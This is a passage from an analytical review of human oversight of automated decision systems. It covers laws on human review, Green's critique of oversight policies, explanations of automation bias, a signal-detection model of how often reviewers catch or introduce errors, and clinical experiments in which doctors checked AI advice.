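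| California's privacy regulations | Whether the rules on automated decision-making apply | The reviewer must "know how to interpret and use the technology's output" | In force since 1 January 2026, with these duties applying from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Whether a review after an unfavourable decision is adequate | The reviewer "does not default to the system output" | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
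| US rules on clinical decision support | Whether software can avoid regulation as a medical device | The clinician can "independently review the basis for such recommendations" | In a 2016 statute; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance in January 2026 |

The UK Act relaxed the rule Britain inherited from the GDPR. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by machine alone if they tell people, let them respond and contest the outcome, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The Act does not define "meaningful" human involvement, but anyone assessing it must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The data protection regulator's earlier guidance, which Green quotes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), says that "human input needs to be meaningful" and that a rubber stamp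 is not enough. Review by an officer in DWP's advances team would probably meet this test, since the officer reads the available information and can approve a flagged request.

California's definition is more specific. The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets these requirements, the technology does not count as replacing human decision-making, and the business is exempt from the duties on automated decisions. As with Article 22, a business gains from claiming that its reviewers are thorough, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on whether anybody checks those claims.

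The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* avoids this incentive because it applies whenever an output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. Someone refused a job, a loan or a public benefit can then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained and have authority to change the decision. They must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits and main factors.

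The Colorado bill's requirement that reviewers not default to the output goes further than the EU AI Act's "remain aware", because it concerns what the reviewer does. But companies must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the bill excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so a fraud flag like DWP's might fall outside it. The bill replaced Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and a lawsuit by x.AI could still delay it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

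The American medical rule applies to the product. Software that recommends a treatment can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, a clinician can examine the basis for the recommendation and need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Time matters more here than in the other laws. In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA treated urgent decisions as a reason for concern about automation bias, because a clinician in a hurry may not have time to review the basis. But even a clinician who is able to review it, as the rule requires, may not do so.

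The four tests cover authority, training, information and, in Colorado, the reviewer's conduct. None requires anyone to show that reviewers catch errors, so it is only assumed that better decisions will follow.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks this assumption is mostly false. He collected 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the documents restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

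Green argues that each approach fails for a different reason. Limits on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial systems, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision. Discretion does not help if people use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. "Meaningful" oversight also requires reviewers to understand the system and judge independently, but explanations can increase people's trust in wrong outputs, and training does not eliminate automation bias.

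Under some of the guidance, regulators should also treat an algorithm's decisions as solely automated if people agree with it too often. This standard can make decisions worse. Suppose a system is right in 980 of 1,000 cases and an office expects its reviewers to disagree in 100. Even a reviewer who reversed all 20 wrong outputs would have to reverse 80 correct ones to reach the target. Green argues that an agency that needs frequent overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

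Green bases a more serious charge on this, that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out a contradiction here, since a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and one that does needs to be accurate and fair enough for that purpose. Because judges kept their discretion, the court could approve the tool without settling whether it was accurate and fair enough to change sentences.

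The argument about legitimacy is strong, but the evidence on performance is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, even when they are bad at judging when to depart from it. So an agency could be right to introduce a system whose errors its staff often miss, if their decisions are still better than before, but it should not tell the public that staff will catch the errors.

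### Making the agency prove its case first

Green proposes that agencies justify a high-stakes system before they use it, in a written report that the public or an elected body must approve. He does not want to let algorithms decide alone.

The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police, because greater accuracy would not make them just. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most routine decisions that follow fixed rules, and too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. An untrustworthy one should have no role in decisions that need a lot of discretion. In the cases between, people would keep deciding without the algorithm unless research showed that it helped them.

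If staff will oversee the system, the agency would also have to test whether they can. Green suggests starting with inexpensive laboratory experiments on members of the public to find problems and possible remedies, then running experiments with the professionals who will use the system. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, such as by checking overrides for racial disparities. For the approval stage, he cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report and get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

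The main attraction of the proposal is that agencies would have to show that oversight works, rather than assume it does until somebody shows otherwise. But the trials would be expensive, and a small authority might give up a useful tool because it could not afford them. Agencies would also be testing systems that they already want to buy, so outsiders would need to see the design and data. Public approval does not guarantee quality either, since a council can vote for a popular system that performed poorly in its own tests.

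Green found no policy that required people and algorithms to be tested together before launch. The draft European standard on oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, which would be a step toward such a requirement if the final version keeps it.

### Who takes the blame

Oversight can also shift responsibility to the wrong person. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

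Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and a commanding officer were disciplined.

A proper investigation by the detective could have prevented the arrest. Anyone told that 96 of every 100 matches are false should treat a match as a very weak lead. But he had not chosen the system or decided to use it in a city with a large Black population, despite its known weakness on Black faces. Blaming him alone would leave those decisions in place for the next investigation. It would be fair to hold people responsible for what they controlled, which means the detective answers for the checks he could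 have made and the department's leaders answer for choosing the tool.

The AI Act and Colorado's bill help by placing their duties on organisations, but neither stops an employer from disciplining the overseer. An officer who signs 200 decisions a day formally accepts responsibility for each one, even if there was no time to read the files.

### What review is worth if reviewers miss errors

Defenders of human review argue that it catches errors, but also that it supports dignity, accountability and contestability, which means that people can effectively challenge a decision. If reviewers are bad at spotting mistakes, that weakens some of these reasons more than others.

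The argument from dignity is that a person should not be handled purely as a set of data. Green accepts part of it, citing work by Reuben Binns arguing that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics or context, and research in which people found being evaluated by algorithms dehumanising. A caseworker who cannot detect a faulty prediction can still listen to a claimant and take an unusual hardship into account, but a reviewer who looks only at the score does neither. In one Australian case, reported in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making*, Uber Eats employees made the decision to remove a delivery rider, but they concentrated on his automated rating, which had fallen below 85%, and did not consider his view. A tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary"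 and ordered the company to reactivate him.

Most policies hold a named reviewer accountable, which is the least defensible form of accountability. The reviewer can be asked for reasons, which is useful, but punishing them for errors that people generally miss would be unfair and would prevent few such errors. The organisation can still be held accountable for the system it bought, the threshold it set and the caseload it imposed. This accountability is worth having and does not require a reviewer for every case.

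Human review works best when the person affected can contest the decision, because that person can help find the error. A driver accused of fraud may know that a passenger changed the destination, which a reviewer might not have guessed but can check once told. The reviewer must still be willing to give the new evidence more weight than the automated output.

Many people will also never request a review. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 100 claimants, 25 of them request a review, and reviewers correct 60% of those cases. That corrects 15 decisions and leaves 85 people wrongly refused. Green likewise objects that review on request leaves people to seek a remedy after the harm has begun, often without the knowledge or means to do so. An agency could reduce the problem by reviewing a random sample of refusals and contacting those claimants itself.

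To contest a decision, people also need to know the reasons for it, and human involvement can make those reasons harder to obtain. The Amsterdam court held that the GDPR gives people a right to information about the logic of a decision only if the decision was solely automated. In the Uber case, the three drivers whom nobody had interviewed won the right to an explanation of how the software had assessed them, but the driver whom Uber had interviewed did not. Metikoš criticises the court's reading of the GDPR, because an algorithm may have been crucial to a decision even when a person made it, and notes that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. Article 86 of the AI Act has since added a separate right to an explanation for decisions based on many high-risk systems.

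## Theories of why people miss a machine's errors

People often miss a machine's errors, although the laws on human review are based on the assumption that a trained person with enough authority will catch them. Researchers have three main explanations: people lose the skill to recognise an error, their attention is elsewhere, or checking takes more effort than it seems worth. An employer needs to know which one applies to choose a remedy, since extra time will not help an officer who no longer knows what a forged document looks like.

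### Lost practice

By the early 1980s, engineers had automated much of the routine running of chemical plants and power stations, leaving an operator to take over when something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that this can make the operator's remaining work harder, because automation removes the easy parts of the job and the practice they provided.

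An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may handle it like a novice. Knowledge fades too, since people most easily recall what they use often. An operator who has to take over also lacks a detailed picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one. Yet operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

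Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, Bainbridge says the operator has "an impossible task", because they have no better judgement to check it with.

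One theory is that people miss more errors the longer they go without doing the work themselves. The first people to oversee a new system still have skills they learned by doing the work by hand, but their successors will not. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Bainbridge made an argument about industrial plants and cockpits but did not measure how fast skills fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* extends the argument to office work with the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The example is plausible but hypothetical. Most evidence of skill loss comes from records of systems in use.

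The "impossible task" argument applies only to some checks. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks, which take less effort than doing the work, from unbounded ones, which require about as much competence as the work itself. An officer can confirm that a bank account belongs to the claimant without being able to estimate anyone's fraud risk. Deciding whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible is much harder, and a person who has stopped writing proofs will probably get worse at it.

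### Misplaced attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks watches the automated one less because the manual ones would not get done otherwise. How much less depends on the person, the situation and the system.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably. But if nothing bad happens for some time, people may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

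Attention can also lapse while a person is looking at the right evidence. Bainbridge described operators who copied down readings without noticing them, and an officer might similarly scroll through a bank statement without registering the name on it. Time stamps or even eye tracking would show that the officer had opened the file, but not that they had taken in its contents.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. This fits their explanation, since telling busy people to be careful doesn't free up any of their attention. Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about training that confronts people with a system's actual errors.

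### Checks that cost more than they seem worth

In the effort account, relying on a machine is a choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people can do a task alone, verify the AI's answer or simply accept it, and that they weigh the likely benefit of each option against its effort, often without being aware of it.

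The researchers tested this in five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being correct and when the AI's explanation was easier to check. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes but helped on harder ones, which took much more work to solve unaided. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people defer to machines by reflex, although a maze game has much lower stakes than a benefits claim.

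Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, express the same idea mathematically. In simplified form:

gain from a check = (system's error rate × chance that the check finds an error × value of correcting it) − effort of the check

Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds half of all errors, and an officer would give up 30 minutes to avoid a wrong decision. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases, the average benefit of checking is 0.20 × 0.5 × 30 = 3 minutes, so the check is worth doing. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, the benefit is 0.75 minutes and the officer skips the check.

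The officer in this example has made no mistake about the system. But if a wrong decision does the office and the claimant harm equivalent to losing two hours, the same check is worth 3 minutes to them even at a 5% error rate. Huang and colleagues show that workers can rationally check less than their employer would want, and that a small change in their ability to verify outputs can make them abruptly stop checking.

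Keeping people vigilant also takes a larger reward as systems become more accurate. For the check to be worthwhile, the officer would have to value a correct decision at 20 minutes of their time if the error rate is 20%, and at 80 minutes if it is 5%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an economic analysis in which Bastani and Cachon reached a similar conclusion, that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

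Skipping a check can also be the right decision. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) notes that calling people over-reliant requires first defining how much checking would be best. It questions whether inspectors should spend much time looking for the one chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI might have missed.

Almost any behaviour fits the effort account if researchers estimate the effort and the benefit after seeing the behaviour. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by varying pay and difficulty themselves.

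### Where the predictions differ

All three explanations predict that people will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, because they get less practice, wait longer between errors or gain less from each check. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. So if a software upgrade makes errors rarer and staff then catch a smaller share of them, an employer can't tell from this which explanation is right. The employer should learn more from seeing how changes to the job affect the share of errors caught.

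| Change in the benefits office | Lost practice predicts | Misplaced attention predicts | Effort predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers earn a bonus for correct decisions | Little change until they relearn the skill | Some improvement, but lapses continue | More checks and fewer missed errors |
| Officers stop answering the telephone while they review files | Little change | Fewer missed errors | Fewer missed errors if lack of time made checks too costly |
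| Officers decide one case in ten without the system | Fewer missed errors after a while | Little change | Little change unless practice makes checks quicker |

The undergraduates in Skitka's flying task had no existing skills to lose, and checking a gauge took only a glance. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, which should have made checking seem more worthwhile. Misplaced attention best explains their errors, since they were also steering with a joystick. It may not explain a lawyer's errors after two years of reviewing contracts.

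People's own reports suggest that they sometimes choose to check less and sometimes lose attention without realizing it. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, much as the effort account predicts. But others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Interviews probably understate such lapses, since people can't report the ones they never noticed.

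### Oversight as signal detection

Researchers also need to measure both missed errors and needless overrides to find out whether an overseer improves decisions. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory, a standard method for studying tasks such as picking out a faint tone from background noise. The signal an overseer has to detect is an error in the system's output.

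Suppose a system recommends either paying or refusing each claim. The officer's response then has four possible results:

| | Officer overrides | Officer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs that the officer overrides. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the officer overrides. A miss can be a commission error or an omission error.

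In this model, every case gives the officer some evidence that the output is wrong. Wrong outputs usually give more evidence than right ones, but the amounts overlap because some honest claimants have odd paperwork and some forgeries look perfect. The officer overrides the output when the evidence passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the officer can tell wrong outputs from right ones:

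d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. An officer who catches 50% of wrong outputs and overrides 4% of right ones has z(50%) = 0 and z(4%) = −1.75, so d′ is about 1.75. An officer who overrode outputs at random would override right and wrong ones at the same rate, so d′ would be 0.

The threshold is c = −½[z(h) + z(f)], which is about 0.88 for this officer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains that d′ depends on how different good and bad outputs seem to the officer, while c measures how much evidence of a problem the officer needs before overriding. A positive c means the officer leans towards accepting outputs.

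The distinction matters because people can catch more errors without getting better at recognising them. If the same officer became more suspicious and overrode 20% of correct outputs, d′ would still be 1.75, but the hit rate would rise to about 82%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that people can do better on a test that scores only hits just by being more suspicious, and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. It also gives a correction for short tests in which someone catches all five errors, where d′ can't be calculated because z(100%) is infinite. Adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors gives a hit rate of 5.5 ÷ 6, or about 92%, which makes d′ calculable.

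*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that a machine's advice can move people's threshold. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, either alone or with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, but there was no significant difference in sensitivity or overall accuracy. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their thresholds were no different. A hit meant finding a theme, so the results do not show how well people catch the AI's errors.

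Langer and colleagues apply the model to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, provided that somebody has first chosen a standard of fairness.

### When an overseer adds more errors than they remove

The hit and false-alarm rates, together with the system's own error rate, e, determine how many decisions end up wrong. Two kinds of error remain after the review. The officer misses a share 1 − h of the wrong outputs, which leaves e(1 − h) errors per case. The officer also spoils a share f of the right outputs, which adds (1 − e)f. For yes/no decisions, where overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one:

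final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without the officer, the error rate would be e. Subtracting the final rate from e leaves eh − (1 − e)f, so oversight reduces errors only if

eh > (1 − e)f

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and the officer who catches 50% of wrong outputs and overrides 4% of right ones.

| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 200 |
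| Wrong outputs the officer misses | 25 | 100 |
| Right outputs | 950 | 800 |
| Right outputs the officer overrides | 38 | 32 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 63 | 132 |

With the weaker system, the officer's review cuts the number of errors from 200 to 132. With the better system, it raises the number from 50 to 63. The officer is equally skilled in both cases, but the better system leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to change wrongly. The review breaks even when the system's error rate is e = f ÷ (f + h), or about 7.4%, where h is the share of errors the officer catches and f is the share of right answers the officer wrongly changes. Below that rate, the office would make fewer mistakes without this officer's review.

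The officer could avoid this harm by demanding stronger evidence before each override. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the officer should override only when the evidence is at least (1 − e) ÷ e times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where e is the system's error rate. This threshold is 4 for the weaker system and 19 for the better one. The officer in the table uses a threshold of about 4.6, which is close to right for the weaker system but far too low for the better one. Raising it to 19 for the better system would cut the hit rate to about 21% and the false-alarm rate to about 0.5%, leaving about 45 errors instead of 63.

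Even with the ideal threshold, this officer prevents only about five of the better system's 50 errors. If the system's error rate were 1%, the benefit would almost disappear. To prevent more errors, the officer would need higher sensitivity, through better evidence or more skill.

Another possible standard, besides beating the system, is that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this "synergy" in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The officer who cuts 200 errors to 132 meets this standard only if they would make more than 132 errors without the system.

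### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally. If a missed error does M units of harm and a needless override does W, oversight reduces harm when ehM > (1 − e)fW. With the better system, the officer prevents 25 errors and causes 38, so the review still reduces harm if a missed error is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a needless override. Unequal harms also change the best threshold. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates it from how often the signal occurs, the detector's sensitivity and the ratio of harms to benefits. An officer should override more readily if wrongly following the system could leave a family without money for food than if it would only delay a payment by a day.

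When a decision has more than two possible answers, an overseer who spots an error may replace it with another wrong answer. If the officer's replacements were right only 75% of the time, the weaker system's 200 errors would fall to 157 instead of 132.

The formula also leaves out deterrence. People may submit fewer forged documents if they know that an officer reads the files, and a provider may test its system more carefully if overseers report its failures. The table does not include errors prevented in this way. But a provider may also take less care if it expects somebody else to catch its mistakes. Overseers' reports can also lower e if developers use them to retrain the system. Gaube and colleagues treat this slower monitoring as a separate layer of oversight.

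The most serious omission is that h and f may change with e. All three explanations of missed errors predict that h will fall as the system improves. If the officer caught only 30% of the better system's errors and still overrode 4% of its right outputs, the total would rise from 63 to 73. But an officer who learned to trust the better system might also make fewer needless overrides. In Benk and Miller's experiment, thresholds shifted between the first and second halves among people who saw plain recommendations or recommendations with explanations, so it is risky to assume that an overseer's rates will stay fixed. An office would need to measure h and f again after a major upgrade.

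### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the overseer's situation rather than from error rates. In their view, effective oversight requires four things of the overseer, which together are also sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Most of these conditions can be expressed in the model's terms.

Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. The formula assumes it, because h counts an error only if the overseer corrects it. If an officer spots half of all wrong outputs but a manager blocks half of the officer's overrides, the effective hit rate is 25%. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.

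Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation and what to do. It corresponds most closely to sensitivity, d′. Expertise and a clear display can improve it, while seeing the system's answer first can reduce it by drawing attention to evidence that supports that answer. Sterz and colleagues note that overseers may also need to understand the system's inputs, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention. For example, an officer who knows that the system never received a claimant's latest payslip has a good reason to doubt its output.

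Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that their mind inevitably wanders. In the model, inattention reduces the share of cases that the overseer checks. If the officer checked half of the files and accepted the rest unread, h would fall to 25% and f to 2%. The calculated d′ would drop from 1.75 to about 1.38, even though each check was as good as before. A low d′ can therefore result from inattention as well as poor skill.

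Overseers have fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Their intentions affect their threshold for intervening. An officer who has to file a report after every override may accept outputs they believe are wrong, and a recruiter who also has to fill vacancies with the strongest candidates may be slow to act on unfairness. The model does not cover bad faith. A racist overseer of university admissions could override high rankings only for people of colour, and an average false-alarm rate would conceal who was harmed.

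Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is morally responsible for reducing the risk only if the first three conditions hold. This is another reason not to blame overseers for failures they could not prevent.

However, the four conditions do not include the system's error rate. The officer in the worked example could be attentive, well-meaning, knowledgeable and free to override, and still add 13 errors to the better system's 50. Sterz and colleagues could answer that this officer does not know enough to oversee such an accurate system, since they say the level of knowledge required depends on the context. That answer is consistent with their definition, but it means an employer must estimate e, h and f to confirm that an overseer is effective.

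## Experiments with doctors and other clinicians

Medicine provides the clearest tests of how often overseers catch a wrong output and how often they reject a right one. Doctors are trained to judge the same scans and symptoms as the AI, and they already have the authority to disagree with it. Researchers can test them on images or recordings from real patients, and can usually check their answers against a biopsy or a diagnosis by a panel of specialists. This check is less conclusive when the task is to rate how suspicious a scan looks, because the reference rating is itself a judgement, and a doctor who differs from it by one step has not necessarily made a mistake.

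### Planted errors

In most of these experiments, researchers plant the errors. They collect cases with known answers, decide which outputs will be wrong, and show clinicians the outputs as the AI's advice. Often there is no working AI. Planting errors lets researchers control how many there are and when they appear.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

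| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct across all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is calculated by weighting the other two by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, so on these averages only the very experienced radiologists did better than the system they were checking, and only slightly. The others followed most of the wrong suggestions and departed from about a fifth of the right ones.

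These figures show that radiologists can be badly misled, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The researchers also chose which scans the system would get wrong. A real system may fail mostly on scans that radiologists also find difficult, or make mistakes so odd that anyone would notice them.

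Dratsch and colleagues also compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading. Part of the gap between 79.7% and 19.8% may therefore come from right suggestions improving the radiologists' answers, and the experiment cannot show whether radiologists are better off without AI. A much larger trial in Swedish breast screening, which Sánchez reviews, suggests that they are not. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and were no worse at clearing healthy women. People who are very susceptible to a system's errors can still do better with it if those errors are rare.

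Dratsch and colleagues mainly measured commission errors. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Because the same readers saw the same scans both ways, the study is better evidence that the AI caused the misses. But the study was small, and its scans included unusually many AI errors.

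### Wrong advice from a language model

Radiologists in these studies always saw the AI's output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, doctors could choose whether to look. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. One group's recommendations had no errors, and the other's had deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

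About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points.

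Physicians who had learned about the model's limitations, and were free to ignore it, still reasoned worse when its advice was wrong than when it was right. The study again compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show that flawed advice was worse than none. As Sánchez notes, it also had no untrained group, so it does not show that the training was useless.

Doctors can also underuse a language model. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians must have ignored much correct advice or failed to obtain it. Goh and colleagues suggested several reasons, such as poor prompting and attachment to a first impression, but did not test them.

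### Separating deference from ordinary mistakes

A doctor whose diagnosis matches a wrong suggestion may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) allows for this by comparing consultations in which the doctor saw an AI assistant's suggestions with others in which the assistant produced them in the background. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The assistant listened and suggested diagnoses throughout, and it made enough errors that the researchers did not plant any.

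When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if the doctor could not. This indicates that about 70% of the agreement with visible suggestions would have happened anyway, because some cases mislead doctors and software alike. A study without hidden suggestions might have attributed all of that agreement to automation bias. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.89 to 5.19) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

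The assistant did help overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with it took 10.7% longer. These results probably overstate the assistant's benefit, because the cases were deliberately difficult and doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

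Rosbach and colleagues used a stricter method in their pathology experiment, comparing each expert's estimate of the share of tumour cells before and after the expert saw the AI's estimate. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the 28 experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

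Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is those 38 cases divided by all 560 estimates. The 560 include many where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher among cases where an expert started out right and received wrong advice.

The AI moved experts to the wrong side of the cutoff for the DNA test more often than to the right side, yet it also brought their estimates closer to the truth. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both can happen because a small change in an estimate can cross the cutoff while a large one may not. If the true share is 26%, an expert who moves from 27% to 24% now gives the wrong answer about the test, though the estimate has barely changed. If the true share is 40%, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% has corrected a serious overestimate, but the answer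 about the test stays the same. Whether the AI made the experts better therefore depends on what the hospital uses the estimate for.

The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images. They gave up correct answers equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. The resulting mistakes were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4 without it, but this difference is tentative because there were only 19 cases in each condition.

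There is better evidence that time pressure increased anchoring, the tendency of people to move their own estimate towards a number they have seen. Rosbach and colleagues estimated that if the AI's figure was 20 points higher, the expert's final estimate was about 8 points higher without the countdown and nearly 10 points higher with it. The experts also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, although less strongly.

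Clinicians who change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing an AI's diagnosis are not always deferring to the AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases the AI had agreed with their original diagnosis, so they were not following it. Clinicians therefore gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in at most 13 of the 1,300 assessments.

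### Noticing that a system has got worse

Article 14 of the AI Act expects overseers to monitor a system for faults as well as judge its individual outputs. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice a system breaking down. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, listened to 40 heartbeat recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. They had learned beforehand that the AI advising them was 96% accurate in validation tests. But its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

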